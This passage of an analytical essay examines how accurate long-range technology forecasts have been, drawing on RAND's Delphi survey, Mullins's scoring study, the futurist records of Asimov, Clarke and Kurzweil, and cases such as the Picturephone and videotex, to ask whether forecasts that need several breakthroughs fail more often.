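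The panels seem to have allowed for difficulty. The science panel's median date for a link between brain and computer was 2020 and the automation panel's was 2010, compared with 1986 for controlled nuclear fusion. At least a quarter of the science panel thought the brain link would never arrive. Applying Mullins's 30% rule to the science panel's date gives a window of 2003 to 2037, so this forecast, which depends on several breakthroughs, hasn't failed yet. Brain implants already let some paralysed people control a computer, but they don't extend anyone's intelligence.

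Mullins took RAND's forecasts from the survey's summaries of the world in 1984 and in 2000, which leave out breakthroughs with later dates. The sample therefore includes forecasts that need several advances only if the panel gave them an early date, and leaves out those it allowed plenty of time. This will make forecasters look worse at handling several advances than they were.

The table below lists nine forecasts from those summaries and the outcomes that Mullins's researchers recorded by 2018. The third column is again a rough judgment.

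| Forecast | Due | Needed beyond 1964 technology | Outcome by 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion as an energy source | 2000 | One main advance | Had not happened |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 2000 | One main advance | Had not happened |
| Primitive artificial life in the laboratory | 2000 | One main advance | Happened in 2010 |
| Correction of hereditary defects by molecular engineering | 2000 | One main advance | Had not happened |
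| Worldwide communication helped by translating machines | 1984 | Much faster computers and a way to handle language | Happened in 2009 |
| Crewed flights past Venus | 1984 | Long-term life support and larger spacecraft | Had not happened |
| People on Mars | 2000 | The same, plus landing and return | Had not happened |
| Propellant production on the Moon | 2000 | Mining, processing and transport | Had not happened |
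| Commercial ballistic transport between places on Earth | 2000 | Reusable rockets, safety and low cost | Had not happened |

One of the four forecasts that needed one main advance came true within the 30% window, and none of the other five did. The difference is in the expected direction but far too small to mean much, and several of the entries are debatable.

The forecast of artificial life counts as a success by a margin of less than a year. Mullins's researchers chose the synthetic cell of 2010 as the event, but self-replicating molecules, which are much easier to achieve, would also have satisfied the panel's question. Since 2018, regulators have approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, so another of the single advances has arrived, more than twenty years late. Fusion counts as a single advance only if we ignore everything a working power station needs besides the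 reaction.

Translation is an exception to the good record of computing forecasts. Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts did well because many of them required only cheaper hardware. Translation also required a working method, which more computing power didn't provide for a long time. Mullins's researchers dated its arrival to 2009, when Google Translate passed 40 languages. The automation panel made a similar mistake about intelligence. In the final round, its median date for a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150 was 1990. A forecast can be decades early even when it depends on a technology with a strong trend, because the trend helps with only some of the requirements.

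The four failed space forecasts all assumed that governments would keep paying for spaceflight as they did in the early 1960s. Several might have come true if the budgets had continued, so the four failures are closer to one mistaken assumption than to four separate ones.

RAND's weapons panel expected money to make a large difference to when weapons arrived. It estimated one date for each weapon under existing policy and another under a crash programme. For more than half the weapons, it expected the crash programme to cut the wait at least in half. When the panel then had to give a single date that allowed for either possibility, the experts' answers were typically more spread out than they had been under existing policy. The experts disagreed about what governments would do as well as about what engineers could achieve.

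The survey's dates are also more uncertain than scorers usually allow for. On average, the middle half of the experts' answers ran from two thirds to five thirds of the time between the survey and the median date. For a median of 2000, that is 1988 to 2024. The 30% rule accepts only 1989 to 2011, so many panel members would have counted as wrong even if the median had been exactly right.

Even so, the panels were too confident. For each event, they gave one date by which they thought it had an even chance of happening and another by which they were 90% sure it would. The 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away. Applied to the final medians, that ratio gives 90% dates of about 2004 for fusion power, 2011 for propellant production on the Moon, and 2018 for general immunization. None of the three happened by its date. Two of them needed one main advance and the other needed several, so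 general optimism about technology explains the misses at least as well as a special difficulty with combinations does.

### The larger samples

Larger samples should leave less room for this kind of argument. Mullins's group had already scored 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, and Fye and colleagues published the results in 2013. They found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than nearer ones, and that forecasts based on quantitative information were more accurate than those made in other ways.

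Mullins then studied only forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, and included subjects besides technology. The researchers extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including the RAND survey, *The Year 2000*, two NASA studies and several United Nations reports. They considered 761 specific enough to check, established the outcome of 435, and removed 12 with extreme errors, leaving 423 for analysis. Only 128 were classed as technology forecasts, and the largest group was about population.

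The next table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. The first percentage is the hit rate under the 30% rule. The second, calculated from Mullins's counts, is the share of forecast events that had happened, however early or late.

| Method | Forecasts | On time | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% |
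| Computer and economic models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Both kinds of trend analysis did better than expert opinion, by more than chance would readily explain. This fits Albright's view that a visible trend is what makes a long-range forecast reliable. But the result doesn't show that experts would have done better by drawing trend lines, because almost every expert forecast in the sample came from the RAND survey, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report. The comparison of methods is therefore largely a comparison of a few documents that forecast very different things. RAND's experts predicted people on Mars, for example, while the United Nations extended population figures.

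The most successful large document was NASA's *Outlook for Space*, with 19 of its 28 forecasts on time. Nine of the 19 were forecasts that radar on spacecraft would come into use between 1975 and 2000 for some purpose, such as studying hurricanes, tracking ships near the poles or measuring glaciers. All nine depended on getting a good radar into orbit and learning to process its data, so their successes were hardly independent. Counting them as one lowers the hit rate for quantitative trends from 49% to 43%, still well above that of the experts.

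These radar forecasts were also easier to get right. They gave a range of 25 years, and Mullins counted any date in the range as a success. The researchers needed at least moderate interpretation to settle 79% of the document's forecasts. One forecast, of "new methods" for handling radar data, was so vague that it would have been hard to get wrong.

The researchers reached opposite conclusions about cloud seeding when they scored two forecasts from the RAND survey. The survey predicted that regional weather control would be past the experimental stage by 2000, and that armies would be able to manipulate the weather. The researchers decided that the first had happened because of a Texas rain-making programme from 1971, assuming that the programme didn't have to work. They decided that the second had not happened because they found no conclusive evidence that anyone could change the weather.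 They scored both forecasts as failures, the first because it came true too early.

*The Year 2000* predicted that by 1982 the storage and retrieval of information would become a "runaway revolutionary process". The researchers counted this as exactly right because TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data on the internet, was introduced that year. The forecast is one of the clearest successes for convergence in the sample, as it brought together computers, storage and communications. But a different researcher could easily have chosen the microprocessor of 1971 or the web of the 1990s as the matching event, and would then have counted the forecast as wrong.

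Mullins reports three general findings that need careful reading, one of which is that every method beat an uninformed guess. In this sample, the expert forecasts had a hit rate of 17%, compared with 21% for the guesser. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing unless the data clearly contradicted it. The data didn't, but that is not evidence that the experts beat guessing.

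Another finding, that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, covers only the 236 events that had happened. The other 187, about 44% of the sample, had not. A few of these can't usefully be called late. Mexico City, for example, had not reached 30 million people by 2000 and may never do so. But where the event was a new technology that had not appeared, the forecaster was too optimistic. Averages that leave out such failures can mislead. The expert forecasts that came true did so about six years early on average, which makes the experts look cautious, but two thirds of their forecasts had not come true.

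The early arrivals are partly due to Mullins reading "by 1984" as "in 1984". The most extreme was a light, rocket-type weapon for soldiers. The researchers decided that the bazooka of 1942 already met the description, which made the forecast 42 years too late, and removed it as an outlier.

Mullins could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate. Mullins tried to predict how many years early or late an event would be from the forecast's method, subject, length and origin, in combinations of up to four. No model explained the required 80% of the variation. That threshold is very high, and the link that Basnet and Magee found between design complexity and improvement rates would also have failed to meet it. The result therefore rules out a precise formula, but some attributes could still matter a good deal.

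The number of breakthroughs was not one of those attributes. Mullins says that the study had rules for "multi-variable and contingent forecasts", but the appendix contains no rule called either. The closest are the rules for splitting double claims and excluding causal ones. One example of splitting in the appendix is a forecast that nanotechnology would grow rapidly after either large companies entered or one highly successful firm emerged. The rule turns this into two forecasts but doesn't cover how to score the first if the large companies never enter, which is the main question with a contingent forecast.

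The researchers didn't always split claims. For example, they kept as one claim NASA's 1975 forecast that reusable, vertically landing, heavy-lift rockets would provide cheap transport to orbit by 2000. According to the researchers, a reusable, vertically landing, heavy-lift rocket existed by 2018 but had not been shown to be cheap. The database lists the forecast as "somewhat realized" and a failure. Separate entries for the four requirements would have shown that three were met about 18 years late and only low cost was still missing.

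### How to test the question directly

Researchers could answer the question much better by recoding the documents they already have. Four of RAND's panels gave dates for 136 items, some of them repeated across panels. Kahn and Wiener's two lists add 125 items, and the two NASA studies would add more. Together, these sources cover several fields and a wide range of difficulty.

The first step would be to count the advances that each forecast needed. An advance could mean a capability that nobody had demonstrated at the time of the forecast. To guard against hindsight, two people should count independently, using technical literature that predates the forecast. They should cite a source for each advance and report how often they agree.

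They should also record whether each requirement could be met in more than one way, whether several depended on the same trend, and whether any depended on government funding. Otherwise cheap communication and a Mars landing would have similar counts of requirements despite very different chances of happening.

A forecast that several technologies will combine should be kept as a single claim, with a date for each technology and another for the combination. This would show whether delays usually came from waiting for the last technology or from difficulty combining technologies that already existed. Forecasts that rest on the same advance, like the nine about radar, should together count as one.

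Timing would be a better outcome measure than the hit rate. For each event, the researcher would divide the actual wait by the forecast wait, so an event expected in 20 years that took 40 would score 2. Events that haven't happened would stay in the analysis, with their waits recorded as at least the time elapsed since the forecast. Medical researchers do the same with patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

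In the exponential model, a researcher using hit rates would need about 700 forecasts of each kind to distinguish those that depend on one advance from those that depend on three. If the researcher compared the logarithms of the waits, fewer than 20 of each kind would be enough, provided that the forecasters ignored the extra requirements completely and every date was known. Real data would require more, since some dates are still missing and forecasters probably make some allowance for the extra requirements, but the old documents could plausibly supply enough forecasts to make the test practical.

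The comparison should stay within one document and one field where possible, for example by comparing RAND's simpler space forecasts with its more complicated ones. That would remove much of the difference between cautious and enthusiastic authors. If forecasters neglect extra requirements, the ratio of actual to forecast wait should rise with the number of advances a forecast requires. If the ratio rises only where the advances had no common trend behind them, that would support Albright's explanation. If it is high everywhere, including for forecasts like fusion, the forecasters' main mistake was to expect each advance too soon.

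## Track records of individual futurists

When a futurist has made dozens of dated predictions, comparing those that required few advances with those that required many is another way to hold the forecaster's optimism roughly constant. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, but several people have scored futurists' records. Their hit rates for well-known futurists range from 3% to 86%, and Ray Kurzweil has been scored at both 7% and 86%.

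### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, asked whether thoughtful people in the past had been hopeless at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right. He settled on Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction, and had Arb Research, a consultancy, score their non-fiction. Readers knew the three for their stories, so their fame shouldn't depend much on the accuracy of their essays. (In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader objected that science fiction may become a classic partly because its future still looks plausible.)

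Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and pulled out every prediction it could find. Scorers graded each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5 according to how far it departed from what people already expected. The table covers predictions 30 or more years ahead, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5. The first three percentages leave out predictions graded "ambiguous or near miss", while the last counts them as wrong.

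| Author | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult only | All, with the middle grade as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) | 35% |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) | 40% |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) | 28% |

Karnofsky judged Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between, and the overall record fine. He conceded that no clear benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one. Leech (2022) reached much the same verdict in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*.

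Asimov and Clarke did no worse on difficult predictions than on the rest, but difficulty here means how surprising a prediction was, which is a poor guide to how many advances it required. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read from books. This came true, and it required cheap screens, storage and fast networks together. Clarke, who had proposed communications satellites in 1945, imagined in 1960 that factories running on cheap fusion power would extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century, but the fusion power never became available.

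Some successful predictions were that something complicated would not happen. Asimov also predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Forecasters who expect combined advances to take a long time can score well with such predictions, which are counted in the same total as the correct prediction about the phone.

Arb's scores also depend on how it divided the text. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke wrote a sentence predicting that the descendants of factory robots would work as undersea explorers, heavy-construction workers, crime fighters, nuclear plant inspectors, companions and astronauts. Arb's data file has separate entries for at least five of these jobs, with four marked right and companions marked wrong. A scorer who treated the sentence as one prediction would have recorded one miss. Arb also credits Clarke with predicting 3D printing, based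 on a passage about machines that organize solid matter "from the atoms upwards", which would be a far greater achievement than a printer that lays down layers of plastic.

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Arb's data collector agreed that most of the entries were extremely far from questions anyone could settle cleanly. Most had no date, so Arb usually filled in the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Heinlein predicted that one electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, and Arb marked this right, apparently because autopilots exist. After a reader complained, Arb changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader considered the prediction plainly wrong.

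A small replication gives some idea of how much the results depend on the scorer. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The models found 15 predictions, and Arb had found 14. Ten predictions appeared on both lists, and seven of those received the same grade.

### Luu's review

Luu, an engineer and blogger, published a much harsher review in 2022. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them by their reputation for accuracy, and all of them did badly. He then added a few people he remembered as accurate so he could compare their methods.

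| Forecaster | What Luu scored | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list of his dated predictions | 7% (4 of 59) |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | Nine predictions from 2004 | 50% |

Yegge's 50% can't be fairly compared with the other three. Most of his predictions looked only five to ten years ahead, all of them were about his own industry, and Luu picked him because he had already seemed accurate. Luu acknowledges that this choice risks bias, but says Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. Luu also argues that futurists rarely get near 50% even over short periods.

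The economist Bryan Caplan reports a score of 100% on 23 bets, the best in the review. He mostly takes the safe side against people who expect something dramatic, so his record is weak evidence about whether anyone can foresee a large change.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's record is the most useful here because he had a theory of why separate technologies would advance together. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation to build the next. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the single curve he plots from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life and brains, to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s.

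In practice, Kurzweil applies his law of accelerating returns to information technologies. But in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he holds that medicine became an information technology when scientists sequenced the human genome. That amounts to claiming that computing, biology and much else share a driver, which would make predicting their combinations far less risky.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI forecasting, had volunteers judge the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. For the first round, *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the text about 2009 into 172 predictions. Nine volunteers rated as many as they wished on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group, from a site where volunteers earned points for good works, the figures were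 30% and 57%.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020, when 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. This time 52% of the ratings were outright "false". Karnofsky reports that "false" and "weakly false" ratings outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" ones by almost three to one.

Kurzweil wrote both sets of predictions at the same time, so his temperament can't explain the drop. But the horizon doubled from ten years to twenty, and the later predictions also required more. The five statements that every volunteer called false were all about lifelike virtual reality, including a fully convincing artificial sense of touch and phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. These needed new displays and touch devices as well as fast computers. We can't tell from the two totals how much of the drop came from the extra ten years and how much from the extra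 requirements.

### How Kurzweil gets both 7% and 86%

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 in October 2010. Of 147, he judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", a combined 86%. He called 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

Armstrong's volunteers judged the same book's predictions for the same year, so the fall from 86% to 42% or 30% comes from how people read and divided the text. Kurzweil reads words like "common" loosely. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts phones in pockets, music players worn as pins, and hearing aids as fulfilling this. He also accepts his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye because such displays exist. Luu rejects a similar prediction, about displays built into glasses, because pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999.

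Kurzweil and Luu also differ on how well a technology has to work for a prediction to count as correct. Kurzweil defends his prediction of a translating telephone because apps that translated speech were on sale by the end of 2009. Luu thinks the technology was basically hopeless in 2010.

The rest of the gap exists mainly because Luu and Kurzweil scored different predictions. Luu used the Wikipedia list because Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's co-founder at Singularity University, had cited it in support of the 86%. But about 40 of the roughly 67 items on that list were due in 2019, nine years after Kurzweil scored his predictions, so the 7% is not a corrected version of the 86%.

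Luu also marks a prediction wrong if any part of it failed. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marks this wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. He also marks "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use" wrong for 2019, although neural networks were widely used by then. Splitting these predictions into parts, as Arb did with Clarke's, would have earned Kurzweil some credit for each. A scorer can therefore make predictions with several parts look terrible or quite good by choosing whether to split them.

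### The dispute over fair scoring

Luu objects that Karnofsky counted Kurzweil's "weakly true" predictions as correct, because Luu considers a prediction false if it isn't true as written. Karnofsky excluded every prediction that Arb gave its middle grade, while Luu would exclude only the ambiguous ones and count the near misses as wrong. Luu would also exclude many of the predictions Arb graded as successes, such as a statement that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could refute.

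Luu's most technical complaint is that Armstrong added up all the ratings in his second round, which shows how often volunteers chose "true" but not how many predictions were true. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 were nearest to "true", while 32 were nearest to "false".

*Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* (2022) accepts the complaint about adding up ratings and reworks the data. Three predictions count as true if the average rating has to round to "true", 6 if the median has to be "true", and 14 if "true" only has to be the most common rating. These counts are 3% to 13% of the total, so the 2019 predictions look poor even under the most lenient of these methods.

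The post disagrees with Luu about near misses. It argues that if someone in 1960 predicts an unlikely event for 2010 and it happens in 2011, the prediction is wrong in a very different way from one that named 1965 and still hasn't come true. This seems right, and the first prediction easily meets Mullins's 30% rule. Strict scoring suits readers who have to act by a date, but for readers asking whether a technology was worth taking seriously, missing by one year in fifty is close to a success.

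Karnofsky thinks past futurists were often overconfident but could still be useful, because a hit rate of 40–50% on interesting predictions is worth having. Luu's grading suggests that this defence does not help Kurzweil, since the few predictions Luu marked correct tended to be dull ones, for example that the world economy would not collapse.

### Six dated predictions

Kurzweil made the predictions below in books and essays from 1990 to 2001. The third column lists the main advances each prediction still required when he made it.

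| Prediction | Due | Needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer defeats the world chess champion | 1998 | Faster computers running known search methods | Happened in 1997 |
| A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations a second | 2009 | Cheaper computing | True, going by peak speed |
| A $4,000 computer does 20 quadrillion calculations a second | 2019 | Cheaper computing | Missed by a factor of hundreds |
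| Cars drive themselves, guided by other cars and roadside sensors | Before 2010 | Computing, robotics and new roads | Missed; driverless taxis came later, without the special roads |
| Remaining life expectancy grows by over a year each year | 2011 | Computing and several medical advances | Has not happened |
| Three-dimensional nanotube lattices replace silicon as the main material for computing | 2019 | Nanotechnology and a way to manufacture it | Has not happened |

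Of the six predictions, two of the three that relied only on computing came true on time, and none of the others did. This is only an illustration, since anyone who picks six predictions from several hundred after learning the outcomes can produce almost any pattern. Kurzweil also predicted that cochlear implants, which need surgery as well as electronics, would be in wide use by 2019, and Luu marked that correct. He also predicted that cables would be disappearing by 2009. This needed little new technology because wireless links already existed, but cables remain common.

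A reader commenting on Armstrong's first assessment reviewed the 2019 predictions in 2020 and found that Kurzweil had expected too much of hardware and biology but had done much better on software, such as speech recognition and live captions. Some of that software had begun to work only in the previous few years.

The two predictions about calculations per second use the same measure and differ mainly in date. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares the second prediction with an iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion calculations per second, and puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold. Graphics cards performed many more calculations per dollar, so a few hundredfold is probably a fairer estimate. Luu refuses to score either prediction because raw operations per second are a poor measure of what a computer can do.

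The two predictions imply about 5,000 times more calculation per dollar in ten years, or a doubling every ten months. A doubling every two years would give a factor of 32. Kurzweil expected the faster pace because, in his theory, a new kind of hardware takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He expected nanotubes to be the main material by 2019. The prediction for 2019 therefore probably depended on a hardware breakthrough, although it appears to require only cheaper computing. A trend can continue for ten years on technology that engineers already foresee, but over twenty or thirty years it may depend on a series of inventions that nobody has made yet.

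### Domain knowledge or too many breakthroughs

Luu attributes the poor records to how futurists reason. The weak forecasters apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they know only superficially, while the better ones know their subject in depth and study their own mistakes. The competing explanation is that weak forecasters predict things that require too many advances. Most of the failed predictions fit both explanations. Kurzweil's prediction about life expectancy required several medical advances, but it also relied on a claim that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the American figure was about 0.2 years.

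Failed predictions that needed hardly any new technology support Luu's explanation. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005, even though he expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Kurzweil's prediction about computers in 2019 also supports Luu, at least in part. Luu recalls that undergraduate courses around 2000 already taught that gains in chip performance were likely to slow. The cables suggest another explanation. *Futurism's Track Record* observes that futurists show little ability to predict which feasible products will make commercial sense or become popular, and knowing the engineering doesn't necessarily help with that.

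Some forecasters knew a good deal about their subject and were still wrong. Clarke wrote technical books on rocketry, yet in 1949 he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who had studied space colonies in detail, thought there would be many of them by around 2010. O'Neill had sensibly argued that a forecast is safer when more than one technology could fulfil it. For example, he said one could have predicted the car before anyone invented the petrol engine, because steam could have powered it. His own forecast had no such alternative, since every version of the colonies needed cheap transport to orbit.

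Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists and, unlike most futurists, expected the usual way of making chips to reach its limits. He assumed that X-ray or electron beams would replace it, followed by optical, molecular or DNA computers. These replacements did not arrive in time. His forecast seems to have failed because it needed too many breakthroughs, although Luu doubts that Kaku understood much of what he described outside physics.

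Luu's best examples of expertise are the memos that Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s. They foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. This was a forecast of convergence, and a good one, but the web, the browser and the personal computer already existed. The memos also gave no dates, so they have no hit rate. (Gates's wallet PC, which was to merge several devices in one, had a more mixed fate.)

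A lack of domain knowledge probably explains more of the misses in computing, while the number of breakthroughs required probably explains more of the misses in space, where public funding also fell short of expectations. Luu's sample can't show which factor matters more, because his experts mostly made predictions about their own industry a few years ahead, based on components that already worked. A better test would be the record of a specialist who predicted single advances well and also made many dated predictions about combinations of technologies that did not yet exist.

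## Historical cases of technologies expected to merge

Histories of particular products are better at showing what held up combined technologies than a futurist's hit rate, which usually shows only how often they failed to arrive. Irmak and colleagues examine five cases of expected mergers, which come closest to the question here. They conclude that the mergers typically took decades longer than expected and often produced something quite different from what the experts had described.

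The reasons given include a lack of customer demand and the decline of one of the original technologies before the merger could happen. A laboratory breakthrough would not have solved either problem. The technologies already existed when the experts made their forecasts, but the product was typically still decades away.

It is hard to know how far this generalizes, because the five cases were hand-picked. If half of all expected mergers came badly late, five chosen at random would all be late only about 3% of the time, so that result in a random sample would be strong evidence that most mergers come late. The calculation doesn't apply here because people are more likely to write about a merger that experts got wrong for thirty years than one that arrived promptly and soon seemed obvious. Wymbs and Schnaars (2004), in *On the persistence of lackluster demand*, call their own case, the video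 telephone, an extreme one, but still draw general lessons from it, including that convergence is not certain and that products that depend on a complex system face more hurdles than stand-alone ones.

Nobody seems to have a complete list of expected mergers to sample from. Jonckheere (2015), in *Technological Confluence*, a master's thesis from Delft, wrote that nobody had investigated how long a combination of technologies takes to develop, and thought that combining might be quicker than traditional innovation. Patent records offer one way to avoid choosing cases by hand. *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (2025) describes a model that learns which classes of technology appear together in patents. The researchers made new combinations by swapping half the classes in existing ones, and used the model to estimate how likely each was to appear. The estimate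 for medical implants combined with the shaping of plastics was about 86%. It is too early to check these forecasts, and a patent that covers two technologies may never lead to a product that people buy.

### The picture telephone

The idea of a telephone with a picture is nearly as old as the telephone. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* traces it to an 1878 cartoon. In 1964 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, opened public Picturephone booths in three cities and charged $16 to $27 for three minutes.

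In 1969, Bell Labs published *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of its magazine. In it, Julius Molnar, the laboratory's executive vice president, predicted that Picturephone would displace the existing means of communication before the turn of the century, much as the telephone had displaced letters and telegrams. He also expected it to make many trips unnecessary and reduce the need for dense cities. AT&T planned to start commercial service in 1970 and expected a million sets to be in use by 1980.

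Nearly everything the service needed already worked. The desktop unit held a camera tube, a loudspeaker and a screen about five inches square. Two extra pairs of ordinary telephone wire carried the picture, one in each direction, with a device about every mile to correct the signal. For distances over six miles, the network converted the picture to digital pulses. Westinghouse, an electrical company, was testing 41 sets in its Pittsburgh and New York offices, and Bell Labs described the users as enthusiastic.

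The engineers lacked a cheap way to send the picture, which used about 300 times as much network capacity as the voice. They had demonstrated a system that transmitted only the parts of the image that changed between frames, but the equipment was complicated, and they could only hope that it would become cheap.

A year after the Picturephone's commercial launch in Pittsburgh, the city had only 33 sets. AT&T gave up trying to sell the service nationwide in 1973, and NYU's *The PicturePhone* puts the cost of developing it at $500 million. The Westinghouse trial had probably misled AT&T because the staff there already had reasons to call one another, while a buyer in Pittsburgh could reach only the few other people who had bought a set.

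Noll's *Anatomy of a failure* argues that technology and cost had little to do with why the Picturephone failed. Noll, a former AT&T manager who had worked on market research, thought most people had little need to see the person they were calling. Cheaper successors failed too, including a $1,500 videophone that AT&T launched in 1992. When Noll asked lecture audiences about video calls, some people wanted to see the other person, but very few wanted to be seen. In 1969, Molnar had noticed the same worry about being seen and attributed it to novelty.

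*Prospects for video telephony*, a reply to Noll, calls this overstated. It points to falling costs, common standards and better data links, and predicts that people at home will use video mainly for routine social calls. Later history supports the reply, since video calling spread once it was free software on computers and phones people had bought for other reasons. Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* contrasts this with the stand-alone appliance people had expected.

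Sceptics also made a forecast that failed. In *When Media Are New*, a history of new communication services, Carey and Elton thought that most businesses would have little demand for videoconferencing, however cheap and well designed it became. They had good reasons. In the mid-2000s, one industry observer guessed that North American office workers did 500 to 1,000 times as much audioconferencing as videoconferencing, and surges in video use after the September 2001 attacks and the SARS outbreak had quickly faded. The 2020 pandemic then made video meetings routine, and they remained so. Earlier demand had been low partly because of the price, the equipment and how few other people had it.

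Whether Molnar was wrong depends on how a scorer reads his prediction. The 30% rule gives a forecast made in 1969 for 2000 a window from about 1991 to 2009. Internet video calls were available well before 2009, so "people will make video calls" would count as correct. "Video will displace existing means of communication" would be wrong even today. AT&T's forecast of a million sets by 1980 was clearly wrong. *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* distinguishes one company's product from the whole class of such services. In this case, Picturephone failed, but video calling succeeded over the internet.

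In a trial in Phoenix, Picturephones linked public defenders with prisoners in a jail annex, but the lawyers visited no less often and total communication rose. Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, thinks this is the normal pattern, and says that for about two centuries people have wrongly expected communication to replace travel. Since 2020, though, working from home has reduced commuting to offices in many cities, so Molnar's prediction about travel may have been several decades early.

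### Videotex

The British Post Office, which also ran the telephones, had hoped to offer its own picture telephone. When it saw that the American one was doing badly, it turned to videotex, a service that sent pages of text and simple graphics from a central computer down the telephone line to a television set. Its version, Prestel, opened in London in 1979.

Carey and Elton collected six forecasts, made in the early and mid-1980s, of how many American households would use videotex in 1990. The median forecast was around 9 million, and the actual figure was about 1 million. These forecasts looked less than ten years ahead, so they aren't long-range, but the shortfall clearly shows that a merger of telephone, television and computer can stall at household adoption.

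Homes mainly lacked suitable equipment. In 1990 about 23 million American households had a personal computer, but only 15% of those computers had a modem to connect them to the telephone line. Even if all of the roughly 3.5 million households with modems had subscribed, the total would have been less than half the median forecast.

The early services were designed to work without home computers. Viewtron, a joint venture of AT&T and the newspaper publisher Knight Ridder, launched in Florida in 1983 with a $900 terminal that had no other use and tied up both the telephone and the television. The partners cut the price, then wrote software for home computers, and closed the service in 1986 after spending more than $50 million. Prestel had the added problem of connecting the television to the telephone line, because many British homes had only one telephone, wired to the wall near the front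 door, and kept the television in another room.

The French government dealt with the equipment problem by handing out free terminals for its videotex service, Minitel, to households that gave up their paper telephone directory. By early 1990 it had distributed 5 million. But average use was under three minutes a day, so equipment can't have been the only thing holding videotex back.

Providers had also misjudged what people would do with videotex. Prestel's designers planned a service for looking things up and at first let users send only a few ready-made messages, but customers wanted to communicate with each other. Viewtron's owners likewise found that e-mail and chat were their most heavily used services.

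The Web finally took off in the mid-1990s. Its technical side came from ARPANET, a network for researchers funded by the US Defense Department. E-mail had not been part of ARPANET's original plan either. Videotex still contributed a good deal. Prodigy, a later American service, combined a low flat fee with advertising, a model many websites would later use, and AOL brought millions of ordinary users online.

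The Web reached a mass public perhaps five to ten years later than those forecasts said, a much shorter delay than the decades that Irmak and colleagues found typical. The wait was longer when measured from the first predictions. Gaines, in *The Learning Curves Underlying Convergence*, dates the prediction that computing and telecommunications would merge to the 1970s and the first major effects of the merger to the 1990s. Home entertainment took even longer. Macmillan's *Media Converges on Our PCs and TVs* quotes a 1978 newspaper article that already called the merger of televisions, stereos and video recorders with the home computer "long-predicted", but it came decades later, when broadband connections were fast enough.

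### Relay satellites and the wallet PC

Some forecasts of this kind did well. In February 1945 Arthur C. Clarke wrote to the British magazine *Wireless World* about three radio relay stations that could together carry television to the whole planet, each in an orbit that kept it above the same spot on the Earth. He thought this was "perhaps half a century ahead", and worked out the idea in an article that October. NASA put the first satellite into such an orbit in 1964, and a commercial one began carrying calls and television across the Atlantic in 1965.

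Clarke was therefore about thirty years too cautious. His forecast is one of the most admired in technology, but it would count as wrong under the 30% rule, which would allow only dates from 1980 to 2010.

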